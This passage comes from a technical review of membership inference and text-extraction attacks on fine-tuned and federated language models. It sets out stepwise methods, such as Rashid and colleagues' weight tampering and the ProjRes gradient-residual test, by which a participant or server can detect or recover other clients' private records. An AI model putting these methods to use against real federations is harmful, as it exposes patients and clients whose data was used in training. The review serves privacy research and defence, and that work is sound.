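In *Assessing Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Tang, Lueck and colleagues (2023) were among the early researchers to study summarisation with this kind of access. They fine-tuned two small summarisation models, BART-base and FLAN-T5 base, on three datasets: SAMSum (invented messenger conversations), CNN/DailyMail (news articles) and MIMIC-CXR (radiology reports). For the radiology reports, the models had to write the radiologist's overall impression from the detailed findings.

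The attacker had separate data from the same source and trained one shadow model on half of it. For each document, the attacker computed three ROUGE scores, a score for similarity in meaning, and the model's overall confidence in its summary. A small neural network then learned from the shadow model how these numbers differ between members and non-members. The confidence score was useless, probably because the model searches for a high-confidence summary whether or not it was trained on the document.

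Tang and colleagues also tested how stable the summaries were. They changed each document slightly, for example by swapping two sentences, and asked for a new summary. Summaries of training documents changed less. Using this difference improved the attack a little when the attacker had the reference summary, raising accuracy on the radiology reports from 67.1% to 68.2%.

An attacker without a reference summary can still use stability, by comparing the model's summaries of the altered documents with its summary of the original. An insurer could use this method with a radiologist's findings even if it had never seen the radiologist's impression. The table gives the results for BART-base on balanced tests.

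| Dataset | Training pairs | Accuracy with document and reference summary | Accuracy with document only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 13,369 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 252,085 | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78,544 | 67.1% | 60.1% |

Even the lowest figure is better than guessing, which would almost always score between 49.5% and 50.5% on the news test's 40,000 records. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the document-only attack found 2.7% of the radiology members and 2.0% of the conversation members, but the conversation test had only 1,000 non-members, so a single false positive was enough to reach that rate.

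The news model leaked least, perhaps partly because it had by far the most training pairs. The attack's AUC fell when Tang and colleagues trained on larger shares of the conversations or the news articles. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiology model leaked more than the conversation model despite having almost six times as many training pairs.

Longer training increased leakage here too. The conversation model wrote its best summaries after five epochs, by which point the attack was already strong. Stopping after three epochs would have weakened the attack considerably with little loss of quality, but Tang and colleagues note that it is hard to know when to stop without running an attack.

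### Stronger attacks on token probabilities

An attacker who can obtain a probability for every token can do better than averaging them. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, examined more than ten million tokens to see where fine-tuning had changed the loss. A few large decreases can dominate an average, but the largest occurred about equally in members and non-members. They mostly involved specialist terms that appear throughout the training data, so the model did not need any particular record to learn them.

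Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on four tokens of a non-member by 4.0, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, where a negative number means that the loss rose, and on four tokens of a member by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The average decrease is 0.875 for the non-member and 0.2 for the member, so comparing averages would identify the wrong text as the member. Counting the tokens whose loss fell would identify the right one, because the loss fell on all four of the member's tokens and on only one of the non-member's.

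The window-based attack counts in this way, using short runs of tokens to reduce noise. For a text of $n$ tokens and a window of $w$ tokens, the score is the share of windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower total loss:

$$T(w) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1} \ell_j^{\text{pre}} > \sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1} \ell_j^{\text{ft}}\right]$$

The final score averages $T(w)$ over several window sizes. Chen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.839 across eleven datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, the window-based attack found 14.6% of the members, while the best earlier attack found 5.2%.

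Ilić and colleagues look instead at the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, meaning those where it gives some other token a higher probability. Training pushes the model towards the correct token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability it already gives that token. The push is therefore 18 times as strong for a token with a probability of 0.10 as for one with a probability of 0.95. As a result, training on a text leaves its clearest trace on tokens to which the model had given a low probability, even if it still gets them wrong afterwards.

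Their attack adds up the increases in log-probability at these positions, relative to the pre-trained model, and divides by the total of the decreases. A high ratio indicates a member. The attack needs no training, only one run of each model per text.

*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) uses a similar idea to attack diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The attack masks the tokens that the pre-trained model is least confident about. Across six types of text, it raised the average AUC from 0.819 to 0.902 against one model and from 0.851 to 0.942 against another.

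Another approach measures how much the model still has to learn from a text. After fine-tuning a model on medical questions and answers, Lu and colleagues briefly trained it further on a mixture of members and non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.125 on members and 0.368 on non-members. An outside attacker cannot train the model, but can imitate the effect with a prompt. In-context probing puts a helpful example $C$ before the input and measures the change:

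$$\text{score} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid C, x)$$

The example may be a similar public record or a copy of the answer with some words masked. If it makes the correct answer much more likely, the score is strongly negative, which suggests that the model had not learned the answer. A score near zero suggests that the record was in the training data. The attacker tries several examples and keeps the lowest score.

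Lu and colleagues applied in-context probing to a three-billion-parameter Llama model, fully fine-tuned to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles for two epochs. Its AUC was 0.965, compared with 0.929 for the loss threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 51.8% of the members, while the loss threshold found 8.8%. A bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.502, so the members and non-members did not differ noticeably in their wording. The attack was weaker against Pythia, with an AUC of 0.845, probably because Pythia makes less use of examples in its prompt.

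On CNN/DailyMail, the attack by Lu and colleagues did far better than that of Tang and colleagues, which had an AUC of 0.56 against BART-base. Access to token probabilities explains little of the difference, because the attack by Lu and colleagues still had an AUC of 0.935 when the model returned only text. The remaining explanations are the better attack and the newer model, which has about twenty times as many parameters as BART-base. The two studies do not separate these effects.

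### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the first epoch

The method of fine-tuning can matter more than the choice of attack. Ilić and colleagues trained three models on XSum articles, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The table gives the share of members that their attack found at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
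| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The LoRA figures are more relevant to federated fine-tuning. They rise with model size, so the protection that LoRA gave GPT-2 may not extend to larger models. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, with a rank of 16. Zhang and colleagues found that higher ranks leaked more.

Fine-tuning with LoRA or adapters can reduce the leakage of training records with little or no loss of accuracy. In *PrivAuditor*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about companies' positions on climate policy. A membership inference attack calibrated against a reference model had an AUC of 0.882 after full fine-tuning, 0.735 after LoRA and 0.675 after training adapters. The model's accuracy on its task was between 66.9% and 67.7% in all three cases.

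Even a short period of training can reveal which records a model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia on seven datasets and found substantial leakage after a single epoch. For GPT-2 XL on XSum, Ilić and colleagues' attack had an AUC of 0.895 after one epoch and found 54.1% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. After three epochs, the AUC was 0.957 and the attack found 90.2% of the members at the same false positive rate.

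Most of the learning also happens early. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with LoRA for five epochs, 74% of the total reduction in loss came in the first epoch. With a constant learning rate, records seen late in training were easier to identify because fewer later updates had overwritten their effect.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their attacks on a Llama model before fine-tuning. On five of their six datasets, the loss-threshold attack had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.51 before fine-tuning and between 0.82 and 0.94 afterwards. The texts were the same both times, so the increase must come from the fine-tuning. On the sixth dataset, the GitHub code with the flawed split, the AUC was already 0.65 before fine-tuning.

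### Does summarisation leak more than classification?

A summariser probably leaks more than a classifier when the attacker sees only each model's normal output, because a summary contains many tokens and a classifier returns only one label. The size of the difference is uncertain because the membership experiments differ in their data, models and training as well as in the task.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) came closer to a controlled comparison in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* by fine-tuning the same model, T5-base, for several tasks. They gave it the beginnings of 10,000 training inputs and used plagiarism-detection software to check whether its output contained material from the rest of the training texts. Fine-tuning the model to summarise news raised the share of outputs containing such material from 14.0% to 22.3%, while fine-tuning it to classify film reviews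 as positive or negative raised the share only from 0.78% to 0.80%.

The news articles and film reviews are different texts, so Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on a single set of clothing reviews. They trained one copy of T5-base to summarise the reviews and another to classify them by sentiment. The summariser again reproduced more of its training data. They suggest that summarising requires the model to retain more details of the input. They also found that larger models memorised more when trained to summarise, but size made little difference for tasks with low memorisation.

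These experiments test extraction rather than membership inference. A model trained to answer with one word is unlikely to repeat a review, but the probability it assigns to that word may still reveal that the review was in its training data.

Comparisons based on membership inference are less consistent. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model to summarise XSum articles and to complete AG News articles. The loss-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.765 on the summaries and 0.594 on the completions. With in-context probing, the AUCs were much closer, at 0.934 and 0.905. Neither task was classification, so the comparison shows only that the apparent difference between two tasks can depend heavily on the attack.

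Which of two datasets reveals more of its members can change when the model and fine-tuning method change. In the plain-text tests by Ilić and colleagues, every sequence had 128 tokens, so neither task nor length differed between datasets. Their attack found more members in XSum than in AG News against a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, but against Llama-2 fine-tuned with LoRA it found 17.6% in XSum and 46.7% in AG News. A study that fine-tuned one model to summarise XSum and another to classify AG News could therefore find a large difference in either direction even if the tasks had no effect.

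Text length probably matters, but the evidence is mixed. When Ilić and colleagues let length vary, the non-members their attack wrongly labelled as members averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. This fits the idea that short texts give noisier scores. But the members it missed were longer than average, at 430 tokens compared with 354. Tang and colleagues found that the members they could identify most confidently had shorter reference summaries than average.

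Training choices unrelated to the task can change leakage more than any of the differences found in these comparisons. Switching GPT-2 from full fine-tuning to LoRA left the attack barely better than guessing, and training for ten epochs made members and non-members almost completely distinguishable, even in a classification dataset. A direct test of the task's effect would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same documents for the same number of epochs, one with labels and the other with summaries, and score only the label or the summary.

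## What can another participant learn from the shared model?

A participant has two advantages over an outsider who can only query the finished model. It receives the global model's parameters every round, so it can compute the loss and gradients for any record. It also knows that its own training records are members, so it can develop an attack using them and some records that nobody trained on, without building shadow models. However, it doesn't see other clients' individual updates, because the server averages them first.

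### What averaging does to a record's trace

Suppose hospital A trains on a note, and the note's log-probability in A's local model ends up 0.50 higher than if A had trained without it. That difference is the note's trace. If A's update has a weight of 4% in the average, the trace in the global model is only about 0.02. For small updates, the change in a record's log-probability is roughly the weighted sum of the changes that each client's update would cause on its own:

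$$\log p_{w_{t+1}}(x) - \log p_{w_t}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\Delta_k \cdot \nabla \log p_{w_t}(x)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the parameter change that client $k$ sends. The other hospitals' updates also tend to make the note more probable, because they train the model on the same task, but they have the same effect on similar notes outside the training data. Averaging shrinks the trace but doesn't usually cancel it, because the other hospitals have no reason to make that particular note less probable.

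A smaller trace is harder to detect because notes also differ for reasons unrelated to membership. If those differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, an attack would have an AUC of 0.96 against A's local model and 0.53 against the global model.

A participant can undo part of the averaging. If participant $a$ knows its own weight, it can subtract its own contribution from the change in the global model:

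$$\frac{(w_{t+1} - w_t) - \frac{n_a}{N}\Delta_a}{1 - \frac{n_a}{N}}$$

A participant that removes its own contribution from the combined update is left with the weighted average of the other clients' updates. In a federation of two, this is exactly the other client's update, so the participant sees as much as the server does. Each additional client makes the average less informative about any one client.

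Nasr and colleagues measured this effect on an image classifier. A passive participant's accuracy at inferring membership was 89.0% with two participants, 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. The participants' image sets overlapped, and accuracy might have fallen faster if each image had belonged to only one participant.

In two other tests, four participants held separate records. On hospital discharge records, a participant reached 62.4% accuracy and the server 66.4%. On shopping histories, the figures were 65.8% and 72.4%. An attacker without access to the individual updates was therefore four to seven percentage points less accurate.

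With three or more clients, a participant that finds evidence that a note was used in training may still not know which of the others holds it. If only some clients take part in each round and the participant knows which ones, it could narrow the search by checking whose participation coincides with a rise in the probability the model assigns to the note.

### Why seeing many rounds helps

If hospital A trains on the same note in every round, the traces add up. After ten rounds, traces of 0.02 each would total 0.20, raising the AUC in the example from 0.53 to 0.76 if the other differences between notes stayed the same. The real gain would be smaller, because training changes a note's probability less once the model predicts it well.

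Nasr and colleagues tested how timing affects an attack by the server, using five snapshots of the training process each time. The attack was 57.4% accurate with snapshots from epochs 5 to 25 and 85.1% accurate with snapshots from epochs 100 to 300. Nasr and colleagues suggest that a model first learns features common to the whole dataset and only later learns unusual records.

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021), eight learners trained a model to predict a person's age from a brain scan, and each then attacked the other seven. The attacks used the global models from the last five rounds, and attack accuracy rose as training went on. When the learners had similar data in similar amounts, the attacks averaged 60.1% accuracy against one type of network and 58.1% against another.

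When the learners' data differed, the reported averages were higher, up to 64.1%, but they included only the attacks that scored above 50%. Between 24 and 29 of the 56 attacks did, about as many as guessing would produce. The higher averages are therefore not evidence that differences between learners' data increase leakage.

An earlier version of the shared model can reveal more than the final one. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues simulated a federation of 100 clients in which the server picked 20 at random for each round. They tracked how strongly the global model favored certain clients' secrets, such as phone numbers, over random alternatives in the same format. This tendency was stronger in rounds when those clients took part, faded between those rounds, and kept weakening after their last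 one.

In the studies of image classifiers and brain scans, by contrast, every participant trained in every round. In such a federation, for example a small group of hospitals, models from later rounds are likely to leak the most. When clients take part only occasionally, an attacker does better to keep the models from the rounds its targets joined.

### A counselling model with two clients

Xue and colleagues tracked membership leakage during the federated training of a language model. For this test, two clients each held 100 synthetic counselling dialogues about depression and anxiety. The clients fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA for 100 rounds, making three passes over their data in each round. The attack had to distinguish the clients' 200 dialogues from 200 others on the same theme.

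A loss-based attack performed close to chance in the early rounds, but its AUC then rose steadily and levelled off at 0.737. By that point the model had trained on each dialogue 300 times, so the result is weak evidence of the risk in a federation that stops after a few rounds, such as the one that trained Li and colleagues' hospital model for two rounds.

The test treats both clients' dialogues as members, so it measures what the shared model reveals about the federation as a whole. A participant, however, would need to attack only the other client's dialogues.

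Xue and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy, in which each client limits the size of its update and adds random noise before sending it. A smaller privacy budget, $\epsilon$, means more noise. The table gives the AUC of three attacks on the final models. The second attack uses only each text's least likely tokens, and the third compares the loss with how much a standard program can compress the text.

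| Attack | No noise | $\epsilon=7$ | $\epsilon=5$ | $\epsilon=3$ | $\epsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.737 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| Least likely tokens | 0.692 | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| Loss and compressed size | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.568 | 0.565 | 0.567 |

The table gives little support for Xue and colleagues' conclusion that noise consistently reduced leakage. No budget lowered any AUC by more than 0.02, and under the second attack the model without noise leaked less than three of the four models with noise did. With 200 members and 200 non-members, an AUC of 0.73 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. Testing every model on the same dialogues makes the comparison more precise than that, but differences this small could still be due to chance.

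The amount of noise is also puzzling. Each client scaled its whole update of millions of numbers to a length of at most 1. By the paper's formula, a privacy budget of 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 to each number. That should overwhelm anything the client had learned, yet the attack worked almost as well as before. The experiment may have used much less noise than the formula gives, so it is weak evidence about what differential privacy can do.

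### A client that tampers with the model

An active participant can use its own updates to make other clients' data easier to detect. In the active attack by Nasr and colleagues, the participant changes its parameters to raise the model's loss on a target record, then sends them to the server as its update. If another participant holds the record, that participant's training sharply lowers the loss again; otherwise, the loss stays high. On the hospital discharge records, this raised the participant's attack accuracy from 62.4% to 66.4%.

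Rashid and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to choose target records in advance. It looks for a type of text, such as sentences containing phone numbers or card numbers, and tries to make the model memorise other clients' examples more strongly. The method relies on the observation that fine-tuning on such unusual text changes some layers, mostly near the model's output, far more than the rest. The attack has three steps:

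1. The attacker fine-tunes one copy of the original model on ordinary sentences and another on the same sentences plus 100 invented secrets. It compares the changes in the sensitive layers with those in each global model it has received. If a global model resembles the second copy and differs from the first, the attacker concludes that a client with secrets took part in that round.
2. It takes the models from those rounds and exaggerates the changes in the sensitive layers. One method pushes the weights further from those of the copy trained on ordinary sentences, in the direction in which they already differ. The other trains a small neural network to predict how secrets alter the weights.
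3. It can stop there and attack the altered models privately after training. Alternatively, it can mix an altered model into the updates it sends to the server, so that the global model and the other clients' later training start from stronger memories of the secrets.

The first step works fairly well. With one victim among the 100 clients, it found 86% of the rounds in which the victim took part, and the victim had taken part in 82% of the rounds it flagged. It needs no help from the server, but it can't single out a client, so everyone with the chosen type of text becomes a target.

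To test membership inference, Rashid and colleagues planted 200 invented secrets in the clients' copies of Wikipedia text. They added 200 similar sentences with different secrets as non-members, so an attacker couldn't succeed just by recognising a sentence that contained a phone number. The attack calibrated its scores against a pre-trained model. The table shows the results for BERT, with accuracy calculated from the published counts.

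| Model attacked | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 24.5% | 33.5% | 45.5% |
| Models from victims' rounds, unaltered | 34.5% | 31.0% | 51.8% |
| The same, altered after training | 49.5% | 37.0% | 56.3% |
| Altered during training as well | 57.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% |

Compared with attacking the final model, tampering during training raised the share of members correctly identified by 33 percentage points, but it also raised the share of non-members wrongly flagged by seven points. Guessing usually scores between 45% and 55% on a test with 400 records, so the first two results are consistent with no leakage. Both forms of tampering did slightly better than guessing.

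The attack advantage rose only from 17 to 17.5 percentage points when the server identified the rounds that mattered and supplied the victims' own models. With this help, the attack found 61.0% of members and wrongly flagged 43.5% of non-members.

Rashid and colleagues had set the attack's threshold to keep false positives at or below 10% on other data. The much higher false positive rates in the test suggest that a real attacker would struggle to choose a threshold for this kind of text. Ordinary clinical notes would probably be harder to detect than the planted secrets, because the secrets look unlike the surrounding text and some versions of the dataset repeated them many times.

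### Recovering text from the global model

Rashid and colleagues separately tested whether the attacker could reconstruct the secrets. They gave the model the beginning of each planted sentence and counted a success if any of its three best completions contained the correct secret. Against Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model, the attacker recovered 125 of the 200 secrets by altering models after training and 137 by also tampering during training. It recovered more when the clients' text came from a smaller collection. These figures aren't membership accuracies, because the test contains no non-members and the attacker already knows how each sentence begins.

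Other researchers have recovered text without tampering. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four clients fine-tune Llama models on emails from the energy company Enron for 60 rounds, using each email only once. They then gave the global model the first 80% of an email and compared its completion with the real ending.

Near-perfect completions were rare, but they became more common as training continued and were more common in larger models. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, their share of completions rose from 0.1% to 1.0% for the one-billion-parameter model and from 0.4% to 2.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Some of this increase may reflect the models learning how Enron emails usually end, which would also help them complete emails outside the training data.

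A participant can improve these completions by comparing the global models from two consecutive rounds, which an outsider who has only the final model can't do. Guo and colleagues' stronger attack favours tokens whose probability has just risen, on the theory that the latest round of training included them. It increased leakage from the eight-billion-parameter model by 13.4%.

*Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attack by a participant that doesn't know how the other clients' documents begin. Five clients fine-tuned models on Chinese legal texts with LoRA for ten rounds. The attacker then prompted the global model to continue phrases that came just before personal details in the attacker's own documents.

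The best attack recovered up to 56.6% of the personal details that appeared in one victim's data but not in the attacker's. Names, addresses and birthdays were the most exposed. The attacker couldn't tell which client a detail came from. A detail counted as recovered if any of the model's many outputs began with it, so a common name or date could count even if the model hadn't memorised it. A recovered name also isn't necessarily linked to the right case.

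A participant can learn at least as much about membership as extraction reveals. If the shared model produces a long passage that it couldn't plausibly have guessed or learned elsewhere, the passage was almost certainly in some client's data. But a passage may have been in that data even if the model doesn't produce it.

### Less memorised text doesn't mean less membership leakage

Most federated fine-tuning uses LoRA, which a study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2026 found reduces memorisation in federated training. Guo and colleagues found the same, but their models with one and three billion parameters also learned less from the training emails in general when trained with LoRA. These models never produced text very similar to the emails, but their training loss stayed high. The 13-billion-parameter model began to reproduce training text soon after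 training started.

Even when LoRA prevents a model from repeating its training text, an attacker may still be able to detect that the text was used in training. Suppose training raises the probability of a patient's diagnosis, at the relevant point in a note, from 1% to 3%. The model will still nearly always write something else, so an extraction test would probably show no leakage. But an attacker who already has the note can measure that probability and see that it has tripled.

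Xue and colleagues' counselling model is an example of this risk, since its clients trained only LoRA matrices and the loss-based attack still worked.

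## What can the server learn from one client's update?

The server receives each client's update before averaging it with the others, so it can measure a record's full effect on that update instead of the small part that remains in the global model. If hospital A sends its parameters, the server has A's local model. If A sends a gradient, the server can apply it to a copy of the global model. A server that does only this is passive, so A cannot detect the attack.

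### Loss, gradient direction and training trends

The most direct attack compares a record's loss with and without the client's update. A large drop suggests a member.

Another attack compares directions. The server computes the gradient that the record would produce on its own, $\nabla \ell(w_t; x)$, and measures its cosine similarity with the client's gradient $g_k$:

$$\cos(g_k, x) = \frac{g_k \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t; x)}{\lVert g_k\rVert\,\lVert\nabla \ell(w_t; x)\rVert}$$

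The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The client's gradient is an average over its records, so each member's gradient is part of it. In image classifiers near the end of training, the gradients of different records are almost at right angles. If the client averages 16 such gradients of equal length, each member's gradient has a cosine of about 0.25 with the average, while a non-member's has a cosine near 0.

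A server can also infer membership from one client's models over several rounds. In *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021) measure the probability that each model assigns to a record's correct label. A small neural network then uses these probabilities to classify the record as a member or non-member. With four clients training an image classifier, this attack was 89.5% accurate, compared with 85.1% for the attack by Nasr and colleagues, which also uses gradients and the outputs of several layers. The attack network took up about 1 megabyte, compared with 1,000 for the one used by Nasr and colleagues.

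As with the attack by Nasr and colleagues, much of that success depended on long training. The attack's accuracy fell to 64.0% with early snapshots, from epochs 5 to 25. By the end of training, the classifier correctly labelled 99% of its training images but only 36% of its test images, so the clients had little reason to train for so long. The attack also needs examples whose membership is already known. Zari and colleagues trained the attack network on 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, and a server would seldom have such a list for a hospital.

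Zhu, Li and colleagues, in *FedMIA*, use the other clients' updates in place of labelled examples. If the clients hold separate records, most of the other updates show how similar an update is to a record's gradient when the client did not train on it. The attack has three steps:

1. The server computes the cosine between each client's update and the record's gradient. It can use the record's loss under each client's model instead.
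2. It fits a normal distribution to the other clients' values. Before the final fit, it drops any value more than three standard deviations above their mean, because that client may hold the record.
3. It finds the share of the distribution that lies below the target client's value and averages this share over all rounds. A high average indicates a member.

Suppose the target client's cosine is 0.08, while the other clients' values average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The target's value is then higher than 99.9% of the values expected from clients without the record.

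Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier trained by ten clients for 300 rounds. It found 68.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 44.0% for the best earlier attack. When the clients trained image generators, it found at most 4.5%. They did not attack text models.

With ten clients, the second step cannot drop any value, because no value in a set of nine can be more than 2.83 standard deviations above the set's mean. This does little harm if the clients' records don't overlap. But if one other hospital has a copy of the same note and its cosine is also 0.08, the share in the example falls from 99.9% to 97.7%, so the note looks less like a member.

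The attack found almost all the members when clients held very different mixes of image classes. Part of that success may have nothing to do with the updates. Zhu and colleagues note that if a client holds only one class of image, an attacker can do well by looking at the label alone.

### Why these attacks weaken on language models

Deng and colleagues tested seven of these earlier attacks on federated language models. The attack that compares clients had an AUC of 0.748 against BERT-Base on a grammar task, but only 0.545 against the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.530 against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

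Fine-tuning takes so few passes over the data that a trend-based attack has little to track. Attacks that rely on shadow models have a different problem, which is that they need a lot of computing resources. Training a shadow model on a sentiment dataset took more than 50 times as much GPU memory as training one on small images.

Comparing gradients works less well when a pre-trained model represents different texts similarly. Among 50 sentences from a sentiment dataset, the hidden vectors in BERT-Base had cosine similarities between 0.91 and 1, and the gradients of different texts were also highly correlated. Suppose every pair of records has gradients with a cosine of 0.9. In a batch of 16, the cosine with the average gradient is then 0.952 for a member and 0.945 for a non-member. This gap is less than 0.01, compared with 0.25 if the gradients were orthogonal, and ordinary variation between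 texts can easily hide it.

These results may understate how well the older attacks work when clients do more local training. The language-model test used a single gradient, which gives a record little chance to affect the loss. On image classifiers, Zhu and colleagues found that their attack improved as the number of local passes per round rose from one to nine.

### Testing whether a record fits the gradient

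ProjRes, an attack by Deng and colleagues, avoids the problem of similar texts by using an exact property of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a hidden vector $x$ of $d$ numbers by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $r$ outputs, one from each neuron. The first matrix of an adapter and the input-side matrix of LoRA both work this way, where $r$ is the adapter's width or the LoRA rank.

Suppose a batch contains $p$ token positions in total, with hidden vectors $x_1, \dots, x_p$. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the output of neuron $j$ at position $i$. The gradient for neuron $j$'s weights is

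$$G_j = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \delta_{ij}\, x_i$$

Every neuron's gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the batch's hidden vectors. The server doesn't know the weights $\delta_{ij}$, but it doesn't need them. If there are enough neurons, their gradients span the same space as the hidden vectors, meaning that each hidden vector can be rebuilt from some combination of the gradients. The attack checks whether this is true of the target record:

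1. The server runs the record through the model up to the trainable layer and obtains its hidden vector $h$.
2. It takes the gradients $G_1, \dots, G_r$ of that layer from the client's update.
3. It finds the point $\hat h$ closest to $h$ in the space that the gradients span.
4. It adds up the absolute differences between the numbers in $h$ and $\hat h$. If the total, called the residual, is below a small threshold such as 0.01, it answers "member".

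In a small example, a layer receives a batch of two inputs, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. If the first neuron weights them by 2 and −1, its gradient is $(2,-1,1)$. If the second weights both by 1, its gradient is $(1,1,2)$. The server receives only these two gradients. Their sum is $(3,0,3)$, which is three times the first input, so that input has a residual of zero.

Now suppose the target is $(1,0,0)$, which was not in the batch. Every combination of the two gradients has a third number equal to the sum of the first two, but $(1,0,0)$ does not. The closest combination to it is $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. The differences between the two are $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac13$, so the residual is 1 and the server correctly answers "non-member".

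The test fails if the batch contains a third independent input, such as $(0,0,1)$, and the layer has a third neuron. The gradients then usually span the whole three-dimensional space, so every vector has a residual of zero and the server would call every record a member.

The test can be wrong even with two inputs. The vector $(1,1,2)$ was never in the batch, but its residual is zero because it is the sum of the two inputs. Such coincidences are very unlikely among vectors with thousands of numbers, provided that the batch's vectors span only a small part of the space. Having many dimensions also makes small differences easier to detect. In a hidden vector of 768 numbers, a typical non-member differs from its reconstruction by only about 0.13 per number, but the differences add up to about 100.

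Identical openings are a more realistic source of error. In a model that processes text from left to right, a token's hidden vector depends only on the text up to that point. Two notes that begin with the same hospital template therefore have identical vectors until their texts diverge. An attacker would need a vector from after that point to tell the notes apart.

### How well the test works

Deng and colleagues simulated 30 clients, divided the training data randomly among them and attacked after about 50 rounds. Each client used batches of 16 texts and trained adapters half as wide as the model's hidden vectors. All four datasets were for classification. CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatical or not, while Yelp, SST and IMDB contain reviews. For each combination of model and dataset, the attacker judged 100 members from the client's current batch and 100 non-members. The table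 gives the AUC of ProjRes, with the best AUC among the seven earlier attacks in brackets.

| Model | CoLA | Yelp | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.000 (0.748) | 0.894 (0.611) | 1.000 (0.713) | 0.807 (0.736) |
| GPT2-Large | 1.000 (0.696) | 0.880 (0.558) | 1.000 (0.720) | 0.819 (0.657) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1.000 (0.569) | 0.940 (0.546) | 1.000 (0.580) | 0.731 (0.553) |
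| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1.000 (0.593) | 0.933 (0.543) | 1.000 (0.584) | 0.867 (0.662) |

On a test of this size, random guessing usually gives an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58. Most of the earlier attacks' results against the two largest models are therefore consistent with no leakage, especially since the table shows only the best of seven. ProjRes scores far above that range in every case.

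The attack was weakest on IMDB, whose film reviews are on average about 30 times as long as CoLA's sentences. Longer texts put more hidden vectors into each batch, so the gradients span more of the vector space. Yelp's reviews are short on average but vary greatly in length. Deng and colleagues suggest that this variation lowered the attack's scores on Yelp because the model pads every text in a batch to the length of the longest.

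ProjRes needs no labelled members to set its threshold, because a member's residual should be zero apart from rounding errors. With a threshold of 0.01, the attack was 100% accurate on CoLA and 92% accurate on Yelp, where it found 84% of the members. It had no false positives on either dataset, but with only 100 non-members, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.6%.

ProjRes does not depend on how far training has advanced. On CoLA, its AUC against BERT-Base was 1.0 after both one epoch and 400, while most earlier attacks grew weaker. It also worked with a single adapter in any of the model's 12 layers. Each attack took about half a second to two seconds, although in these timings Deng and colleagues ran only the first two layers of the two largest models. Jiang and Shen, who designed a defence against ProjRes, also report that the original attack separated members from non-members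 well for every model and dataset they tried.

### Larger batches

To find when a batch would become too large for an attack on its gradients to work, Deng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 on SST with batches of 1 to 1,024 sentences. They compared five kinds of trainable layer. Two were already part of the model (the query projection in the attention mechanism and the down-projection in the feed-forward block), and three were added modules.

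| Trainable layer | Neurons | $b=64$ | $b=128$ | $b=256$ | $b=896$ | $b=1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-projection | 5,120 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| Query projection | 5,120 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.943 | 0.953 |
| Wide adapter | 4,267 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.946 | 0.744 |
| Narrow adapter | 2,560 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.947 | 0.696 | 0.637 |
| LoRA | 2,560 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.949 | 0.958 |

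The AUC was 1.000 for every layer at batch sizes up to 64. It declined at larger batch sizes, most of all for the adapters. An adapter's activation function can leave some neurons inactive, and an inactive neuron contributes no gradient. That may explain why LoRA, which has no activation function, leaked more than an adapter with the same number of neurons.

The published results for some larger batches appear to contain a copying error. In all five rows, the values for batch sizes of 384 and 640 are identical, as are those for 512 and 786. At most two of these four columns can be correct, so the results give little information about the shape of the decline between batch sizes of 256 and 896.

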